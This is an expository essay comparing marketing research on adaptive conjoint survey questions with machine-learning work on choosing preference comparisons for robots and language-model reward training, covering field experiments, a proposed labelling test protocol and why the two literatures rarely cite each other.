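Marketing researchers can't observe a buyer's true partworths, so they judge a set of questions by how well the resulting estimates predict the buyer's other choices. They randomly assign people to the competing sets of questions so that differences in taste and care roughly even out. Everyone also makes holdout choices, which the researchers leave out of the estimation. Without these, a method could look accurate merely because it fits the answers used in the estimation, which the 2004 polyhedral method was designed to do.

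In some studies, the choices also have consequences, which marketers call incentive alignment. For example, a researcher might tell laptop buyers that they will receive the laptop they picked in one randomly drawn question, plus whatever is left of a fixed budget. A careless answer could then cost them several hundred dollars.

### Corks and screw caps

The 2007 field study by Toubia and colleagues was the first to check whether polyhedral choice questions predict real choices. A Napa Valley maker of bottle closures and several US wineries wanted to know whether wine drinkers would accept screw caps. The 2,255 participants subscribed to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The wines varied in closure, type, region, winery and price.

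Each person answered two blocks of 12 questions, with unrelated questions in between. In each block, one method chose the first ten questions and the last two were random holdouts. People then ranked six cases of wine, knowing that they had a 1 in 200 chance of winning $100 worth of their highest-ranked wine in stock. (For legal reasons, the Australians' ranking was hypothetical.)

One block was adaptive and the other fixed, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same person. They also paired methods that used similar information. They compared the original polyhedral method with a conventional orthogonal design, neither of which used a pilot study. They compared the 2007 version, which allows for mistakes, with a fixed design that used Huber and Zwerina's swapping and relabelling, and both relied on a pilot with 66 people. The table shows the average correlation between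 the predicted and actual rankings of the six cases.

| Comparison | People | Adaptive questions | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand, no pilot | 527 | 0.468 | 0.430 |
| Australia and New Zealand, with pilot | 525 | 0.483 | 0.449 |
| United States, with pilot | 1,203 | 0.300 | 0.293 |

Adaptive questions did somewhat better in Australia and New Zealand. The gain over the pilot-informed design was statistically significant (p < 0.02), while the gain over the conventional design was borderline (p < 0.07). In the US, the pilot-informed design did about as well as the adaptive one. The researchers did not fully control who took which version, and no Americans took the conventional version, which was designed without a pilot.

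Simulations in the same paper suggest that a pilot is enough when people have similar tastes. In that case, with hierarchical Bayes estimates, the pilot-informed design had lower typical errors than the adaptive method used in the field study, at 0.597 against 0.612 for inaccurate respondents and 0.404 against 0.438 for accurate ones. This makes sense, because the designer learns about the average person from a pilot, and most people are close to the average when tastes are similar. When tastes varied, the adaptive method had lower errors than the pilot-informed design, at 0.586 against 0.610 for inaccurate respondents and 0.487 against 0.514 for accurate ones.

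The estimation method mattered more than the choice of questions. Across the whole field study, hierarchical Bayes estimates had an average correlation of 0.411 with the actual rankings, compared with 0.366 for the best alternative. The correlations in the table are averages over four estimation methods, three of which come from the polyhedral approach, so a researcher who uses only hierarchical Bayes might gain less from adaptive questions than the table suggests. In the simulation with inaccurate respondents and varied tastes, adaptive questions reduced the error by 0.157 with the simplest polyhedral estimates but by only 0.024 with hierarchical Bayes.

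Questions that predict about equally well can still lead to different decisions. In the US, the fixed questions implied that screw-cap wines with a $10 discount would win 44.3% of the market for higher-priced wines, while the adaptive questions implied 39.8%. The ranking task gives little reason to trust one figure over the other.

### Surveys with real consequences

Four later experiments, with 1,258 participants in all, compared adaptive questions with incentive alignment. The products were pizza menus, game-console bundles, food processors and fitness trackers. The adaptive surveys used a newer Sawtooth program for choice questions, in which people build their ideal product, say which similar products they would consider, and then pick winners in a knockout tournament among those products.

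The food-processor experiment tested every combination of the two ideas. Each participant had a 1 in 30 chance of winning a food processor plus the difference between its price and €400 in cash. In two of the four survey groups, the survey answers could determine which processor a winner got. In the other two, only the holdout choices could. The table shows how often the estimates correctly predicted a person's choice, averaged over three holdout tasks. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

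| | Survey answers hypothetical | Survey answers could decide the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 22.5% | 32.4% |
| Adaptive questions | 37.6% | 45.7% |

Adaptive questions and real consequences both helped, and their benefits added up. But a fixed survey with consequences did not differ significantly from an adaptive survey without them, either here or when the researchers combined three of the experiments (p = 0.13). In the pizza experiment, the fixed survey with consequences predicted each menu's share of choices more accurately, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the adaptive survey without consequences.

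These experiments don't isolate the effect of question selection, because the adaptive program also asks about must-haves, varies the format and takes longer. The extra time alone probably doesn't explain its advantage, since adding questions to the fixed surveys eventually stopped improving their predictions. But a designer who copied only the rule for choosing the next question might not get the same gains.

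The researchers also asked two market research companies for quotes. With 100 participants, each percentage point of accuracy above chance cost about €512 with the hypothetical fixed survey and €211 with the adaptive survey with consequences. With more than about 650 participants, the hypothetical adaptive survey was the cheapest by this measure, because the total cost of prizes rises with the sample size.

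Hired labelers who are paid the same whichever chatbot response they choose are in much the same position as the people in the hypothetical surveys. The owner of a household robot has more reason to answer carefully, because the robot will act on the answers.

### Why simulated annotators favour the adaptive method

Machine-learning researchers usually test a new method on simulated annotators first. A program draws a set of true weights and answers each question according to the logit formula, which the learner also assumes. The researcher then plots how quickly the estimated weights approach the true ones.

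Such a simulation is useful for finding mistakes in a program, and it lets researchers measure errors in the weights directly. But it favours the adaptive method. A program that asks random questions uses its model of the person only to estimate the weights. An adaptive program also uses the model to choose the questions, so it gains more when the model is exactly right and can lose more when the model is wrong.

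Under the logit model, an answer to a close question, where the options' utilities differ by 0.5, carries 2.2 times as much information as an answer to one where they differ by 2, if the options' features differ by the same amount in both. If real people guessed on a third of the close questions and on none of the others, the close questions would carry slightly less information than the others, even if the learner accounted for the guessing. A simulated annotator doesn't guess this way, get tired or take longer on hard questions.

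Yin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Discrete Choice Experiments with Machine Learning Guided Adaptive Design*, show how much it can help to use a model that matches the true utility function. They simulated people choosing between products with ten optional features and tried to find the product with the highest average utility. When utility was a weighted sum of the features, ordinary logit and hierarchical Bayes models found good products with few respondents. Both did much worse when the features interacted or when a neural network generated the utilities.

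Yin and colleagues' adaptive method does not assume a weighted sum. It found the best product with fewer than 100 respondents in all three cases, though the simpler models beat it in the first case with very few respondents. This is a better test than most because it varies the shape of the utility function. But the simulated people made logit errors in every case, so the test doesn't show what happens when close questions make people careless.

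### Choosing who gets a hospital bed

The robust elicitation method of Vayanos and colleagues, which looks for a recommendation that is good under every plausible set of weights, had also done well in simulations. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tried it on people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. Participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 and compared policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients get a critical-care bed.

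The researchers used British data to simulate the results of 25 policies. Each policy had 16 features, including the number of life-years saved and the survival rate in each of six age groups. Participants answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten chosen at random. Half answered the random questions first, and everyone solved three short puzzles between the two sets. The researchers had computed in advance the next robust question for nearly 30,000 possible sequences of answers, so nobody had to wait.

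The program then recommended one policy from each set of ten answers, using the same robust rule for both. In the last question, participants chose between the two recommendations without knowing which was which. This tests what the designer cares about without requiring anyone to know the true weights. Johnston and colleagues say their design most closely resembles the wine study.

After careless and repeated responses were removed, 193 participants remained. On the last question, 94 preferred the recommendation from the adaptive questions, 61 preferred the one from the random questions, and 38 were indifferent, in some cases because both recommendations were the same policy. The paper describes this as a 21% advantage, which is the difference between the shares of people who preferred each recommendation (about 61% and 39%), excluding those who were indifferent. If the questions made no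 difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

This is good evidence that adaptive questions can help real people when there are only ten questions and 16 features. People's tastes also varied enough to make adaptation useful, since 128 participants gave a sequence of answers to the robust questions that nobody else gave. However, the experiment didn't include a well-designed fixed questionnaire, and a pilot with a few dozen people might have produced ten fixed questions that did just as well. About half of the participants said they worked in healthcare, and nobody's choices affected a real patient.

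### Random pairs for language models

Recent comparisons on language models differ on whether active selection is worthwhile. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the model writes new responses throughout training and a judge labels some of them. The active method first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest implied reward gaps. The experiments covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions.

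Active selection did not consistently raise the trained model's win rate against its starting point. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, one of the models did worse with active selection than with random pairs. Active selection also made each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model take about 20 times as long. The extra time might be acceptable when each label comes from an expensive specialist, but only if the selected pairs produce more useful labels than random ones.

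There was one exception, when Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, to be harmless. With two of the judges, training on random pairs lowered its average score on standard tests of general ability by 10 to 12 percentage points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The differences were much smaller for stronger models. With a weak judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons while losing more than 10 points on the standard tests, so a high win rate alone is poor evidence that training worked.

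*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports more positive results for active selection, matching or beating earlier ways of building preference datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. The two results may be compatible. *ActiveUltraFeedback* chooses between responses from 30 language models, which differ a lot in quality, while Oh and colleagues used responses from a single model. Both methods favour pairs with large estimated gaps in quality, and this can help more when the responses vary more in quality.

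Noise may also reduce the differences between methods. *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that active methods will perform similarly on very noisy datasets. Even a well-chosen question yields little information if the answer is nearly random. The paper also reports that rival active methods were inconsistent, with one doing well in the first round of selection and badly in later ones.

AI systems supplied the labels in both 2026 comparisons. Oh and colleagues used reward models and GPT-5 models, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* used a large language model. These judges are more realistic than a logit formula, since nobody built them to match the learner's assumptions. But boredom doesn't affect their answers, and the pairs that are difficult for them may differ from those that are difficult for people. In some of Oh and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 models both labelled the training pairs and judged the results,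 so an apparent improvement could reflect a quirk of the judge.

Researchers have partly learned marketing's lesson about testing. Johnston and colleagues adopted the wine study's approach and credited it. Robotics researchers have also run user studies, though the study of easy questions had no simple baseline. The two language-model comparisons include random selection, which is a demanding baseline, but they use AI judges instead of people and do not include a fixed design based on a pilot.

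### A test protocol

A developer who buys human labels could run a fair test as follows:

1. **Use two simple baselines.** Assign labelers at random to random pairs, a fixed set of pairs based on a pilot (such as the first weekly delivery), or adaptive pairs. Fit the same kind of reward model to all three sets of answers, since the estimation method can matter more than the questions.

2. **Hold out pairs that no learner chose.** Draw them at random from the kind of responses the finished system will write, and ask labelers from all three groups about them. Testing each model on its own questions would be misleading. Even a perfect reward model would predict only 62% of answers when every gap is 0.5, but 88% when every gap is 2. A separate group of people who answered none of the training questions would show whether the results carry over to others.

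3. **Compare the finished systems too.** Ask people to choose between their outputs without saying which is which, and check that other abilities have not suffered. In the hospital study, 155 people with a preference were enough to detect a split of 61 to 39. Reliably detecting a split of 55 to 45 would take about 800 independent choices.

4. **Match the labelling time as well as the number of labels.** Suppose the adaptive method needs 70 labels where random selection needs 100, but its closer pairs take 12 seconds each instead of 8. The adaptive labels then take 14 minutes and the random ones just over 13, so the saving has disappeared. Record any time that labelers spend waiting for the next question, and report the computing cost separately.

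5. **Repeat some questions.** Ask the same person again later, with the two options in the opposite order. If people give the right answer 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will repeat their answer 82% of the time. A reward model that predicts 88% of their answers is then close to the limit. Repeats can also test the logit model. At a gap of 1, it predicts that people will repeat their answer 61% of the time, but if they guess on a third of the questions, this falls to 55%. About 500 repeated questions would usually be enough to detect the difference. At a gap of 0.5 the figures are 53% and 51%, so the check would need thousands of repeats, and it is better to start with pairs that are a little further apart.

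## Why the two literatures rarely cite each other

Johnston and colleagues tested adaptive questions about hospital beds and said their design most closely resembled the wine study from marketing. Researchers who learn rewards from choices seldom acknowledge marketing in this way, even when they are solving the same problem.

The table below covers eight papers from 2017 to 2026 on which preference questions to ask. Earlier sections described all but one, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), in which Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences. Four of the papers were chosen because they cite conjoint analysis. The other four, two on robots and two on language models, do not cite it but were chosen because their methods resemble marketing's. The sample is small and not random, so the even split does not show how common such citations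 are. The table is more useful for seeing who cites marketing research and for what purpose.

| Paper | Field | Cites conjoint work? | Some older sources for the choice model or the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallone and colleagues, 2017 | Operations research | Yes | Lindley (1956) and MacKay (1992) on entropy |
| Vayanos and colleagues, 2020 | Operations research | Yes | McFadden (1974) |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | Language models | Yes, in a list | Emery and Nenarokomov (1998) on experimental design |
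| Fukuda and Inoue, 2026 | Applied physics and control | Yes, in passing | McFadden (1974) |
| Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018 | Robotics | No | None given for the logit formula |
| *Asking Easy Questions*, 2019 | Robotics | No | Krishnan (1977) on choices with ties |
| Han and colleagues, 2026 | Language models | No | Bradley and Terry (1952), Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008) |
| Zhao and Jun, 2026 | Language models | No | Bradley and Terry (1952), Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960) |

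Johnston and colleagues could be a fifth exception, but they were testing the method of Vayanos and colleagues, so their citation is not independent evidence.

### The operations researchers

Operations researchers wrote two of the four papers that cite conjoint analysis, and those two make by far the most use of it. Pallone and colleagues, at Cornell's school of operations research, list conjoint analysis among their keywords. They present the polyhedral methods as the marketing community's approach to adaptive questions, then ask what the best approach would be.

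Vayanos and colleagues use the marketing work to improve their own method. Because they had read about two earlier error models, they could improve on both. Their model avoids the many overlapping sets of the 2007 polyhedral method. It also limits the size of the errors, whereas Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) limited how many answers could be wrong but not by how much. Under that earlier rule, if a buyer who would pay $800 for a lighter laptop refused to pay $10 for one, the program would treat this as no worse than a slip between two nearly equal options. Limiting the size of the errors rules out very unlikely mistakes.

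The marketing literature was also easily accessible to operations researchers, because choosing a polyhedral question is an optimisation problem and people from their own field, such as Bertsimas, have published on conjoint analysis.

But working in a related department does not guarantee that researchers will cite conjoint studies. Han and colleagues cite none among the 24 references in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, although one of the three has an email address at Columbia's department of industrial engineering and operations research and another has one at Columbia's business school, where Toubia has also taught.

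Fukuda and Inoue work in an applied physics department and relate their questionnaires to control engineering, where people have long designed experiments to learn how a system behaves. In one sentence about experimental design, they cite a 2011 comparison of estimation methods for choice-based conjoint, a chapter by Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser, and a 2025 paper on choosing comparisons for language-model reward models. They treat all three as examples of the same thing, which is roughly the argument of the earlier sections, but they do not discuss the connection.

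### What a citation is worth

Three of the four exceptions cite Green and Srinivasan's 1978 review of conjoint analysis. It is the only work Li and colleagues cite for conjoint analysis, in a sentence that also covers bandits, recommender systems, inverse reinforcement learning and several other approaches.

A 1978 review can explain what conjoint analysis is, but it predates the efficient choice designs, the hierarchical Bayes of 1996, the polyhedral questions of 2004 and the bias that Hauser and Toubia reported in 2005. A reader who followed only this reference would learn almost none of the lessons in the earlier sections.

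The study by Li and colleagues might have gained from a closer reading of the marketing literature. They recruited 388 people and gave each of them up to five minutes with one of several methods. GPT-4 asked some people open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and showed others examples it had made up. Other groups wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted their decisions about which articles to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

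In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information about the person. The difference may have been noise, but some people also broke their own rules. One person wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted an address ending in .edu. Market researchers adopted conjoint analysis because of this kind of problem.

Yet the results only partly support marketing's approach. GPT-4's yes-or-no questions, many of them about general preferences, led to better predictions than written paragraphs did in every task, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. For article recommendations, GPT-4's open-ended questions also led to better predictions than asking people to label articles, whether a program picked the articles at random or for variety. Li and colleagues did not include a conjoint survey, which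 would have been an informative comparison, especially for the email task, where an address has a short list of features.

### What marketing took from machine learning

Marketing researchers have been borrowing from machine learning for two decades. In 2005, Evgeniou and colleagues adapted support vector machines to conjoint analysis. A support vector machine is a classifier that tries to separate two groups of examples by a wide margin. With choices, the researcher looks for weights that put each chosen option at least one unit of utility above the rejected one, by minimising

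Σ max(0, 1 − w · z) + λ‖w‖²

Here z is the chosen option's features minus the rejected option's, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The loss for a choice is 0 if its utility gap is 2, 0.5 if the gap is 0.5, and 2 if the weights favour the rejected option by 1. The logit losses for the same choices are 0.13, 0.47 and 1.31. With the penalty, the buyer who picked the lighter laptop all five times gets a partworth of at most 1, instead of infinity.

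Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser put machine learning in the title of their 2007 chapter on conjoint methods, and Dzyabura and Hauser did the same in a 2011 paper on the rules people use to decide which products to consider. Pallone and colleagues note that Dzyabura and Hauser chose questions to reduce entropy. This was eight years before *Asking Easy Questions* recommended the same approach for robots. More recently, Liu and Zhang tried a pretrained network on yoghurt purchases.

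This suggests that methods pass more easily from machine learning to marketing than the other way. Machine-learning researchers usually present a new method as a general tool, so a marketer with a suitable problem has a reason to look at it. Conjoint researchers usually present theirs as a way to study consumers, so a roboticist has less reason to open a paper about executive education or wine, even if the mathematics would help.

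The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the marketing researchers in these four examples borrowed classifiers and active learning, not results about reward models. Three of the examples also predate the 2017 papers that began modern RLHF and volume removal. The examples are therefore evidence that marketing researchers read machine learning in general, but not that they follow reward learning.

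### Different words

If different vocabulary is why the fields rarely cite each other, researchers who cite marketing should be the ones who describe their problem in terms similar to marketing's. The table fits this fairly well. Pallone and colleagues, Vayanos and colleagues and Li and colleagues all write about eliciting preferences, and Fukuda and Inoue write about questionnaires. The four papers without conjoint citations describe their subject as reward learning, active preference learning or post-training.

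The words may come from the reading, though, because someone who has read conjoint papers is likely to pick up their terms. In one case, sharing a field and a vocabulary also did not help. Vayanos and colleagues review a separate line of AI research on preference elicitation that goes back to at least 2000. Within it, Wang and Boutilier (2003) and Boutilier and colleagues (2006) used polyhedra to represent uncertainty about a person's utilities, at about the same time as marketing used polyhedra, and asked questions about gambles. For instance, a laptop buyer might choose between getting a particular laptop for sure and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best model and a 30% chance of the worst.

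Neither Han and colleagues nor Zhao and Jun cite any of this work, although it is AI research on preferences. They probably would not have cited the marketing papers even if those papers had used the term "reward weight" instead of "partworth".

The age of the marketing work seems to be part of the reason. Of the 35 references in Zhao and Jun, 24 date from 2020 or later and only four from before 2010. Of the 24 in Han and colleagues, 15 date from 2020 or later and five from before 2010. Most of marketing's results on choice questions appeared between 1996 and 2007. They are too old to turn up in a search for recent work on RLHF, and too specialised to be classics like the Bradley–Terry paper. But Han and colleagues do cite two specialised statistics papers from about that time, a 2005 paper on adaptive paired comparisons and the 2008 paper on locally optimal designs.

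### Journals, conferences and commercial software

Reward-learning papers do cite journal articles, although machine-learning researchers mostly read and write conference papers. Han and colleagues took their two sources on paired comparisons from statistics journals, and *Asking Easy Questions* took its model of the "About Equal" answer from *Management Science*. Marketing researchers' practice of publishing their main results in journals is therefore probably not the main reason the two literatures rarely cite each other.

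In the second example, the robotics researchers needed a formula for people who cannot tell two options apart, and they found one from 1977 in *Management Science*, a business journal. A formula is easier to search for than a warning, because somebody who doesn't yet suspect that balanced questions make people careless has no reason to look for evidence of this.

A milder version of this explanation is that conference reviewers don't know the marketing literature, so they never ask authors to discuss it. This is plausible, but reference lists don't show whether it is true.

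Commercial software may also have contributed to the gap, since Johnson's ACA was a product and marketers have reported many practical findings at a software company's conferences. It is probably not the main reason, though, because neither robotics paper in the table cites the polyhedral papers, which appeared in journals.

Software may have had more effect on which lessons are hard to find. A researcher who read only Huber and Zwerina's 1996 journal paper would learn about the gains from utility balance, but not that Huber was later disappointed with it. He reported this in a conference volume from Sawtooth, a software company.

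### Common ancestors

A researcher who has Bradley and Terry's paper can use the logit model without reading any marketing research. If the two fields rarely cite each other because they drew on the same statistical sources, we would expect reward-learning papers to cite those sources directly, and the two fields to agree more on the mathematics than on anything else.

Three of the four papers without conjoint citations fit the first prediction, since they cite older work on choice models or statistical design. The fourth, by Bıyık and Sadigh, is almost a stronger case, because it introduces the logit formula as a common noise model and gives no source for it, as one might do with the normal distribution.

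Some of the missing citations are also unobjectionable because both fields drew on the same earlier work. Han and colleagues learned from Graßhoff and Schwabe that the best comparisons depend on the unknown utilities, so they did not need to cite Huber and Zwerina for the same point. Similarly, in 1956 Lindley proposed choosing experiments by information gain, and in 1992 MacKay applied the idea to active learning. Dzyabura and Hauser later used it in marketing, and others used it in robotics. The robotics researchers did not rediscover a marketing finding, since the idea was available to them from this earlier work.

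The earlier sections also support the second prediction reasonably well. The fields share the logit model, D-optimality and shrinkage, but much less of what marketing learned by testing these tools on people. Nobody could infer from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons that real respondents would make larger errors on balanced questions, or that a pilot study might do about as well as an adaptive program. The fields' shared origins therefore explain why researchers felt no need to look at marketing, though they could still have learned from it.

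### Different goals

Different goals are a poor explanation for the missing citations. Market researchers want to forecast what people will buy, while RLHF researchers want a better language model. But robotics researchers have a goal closer to that of conjoint analysis, because they estimate one person's weights on a handful of features. If goals explained the pattern, the two robotics papers in the table would be the most likely to cite conjoint analysis, but neither does.

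A different goal can even be a reason to cite other work. Vayanos and colleagues want to recommend a good policy rather than estimate preferences precisely, and they discuss the conjoint literature partly to explain that difference. Han and colleagues cite other machine-learning work that designs comparisons to rank items correctly or for a bandit problem, then point out that their own aim is a better trained model. They could have drawn the same contrast with marketers who design comparisons to estimate partworths.

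Of these explanations, common ancestry fits the table best, though vocabulary and age also seem to contribute. But eight papers are too few to separate the causes cleanly, and a missing citation does not prove that the researchers were unaware of the work. They may have thought it irrelevant or cut it for space. Stanford's course on learning from human preferences lists conjoint analysis among the topics it does not cover, so its teachers evidently know of it. Asking a few dozen reward-learning researchers whether they had heard of conjoint analysis, and what they thought it was for, would probably be more informative than a longer table of references.
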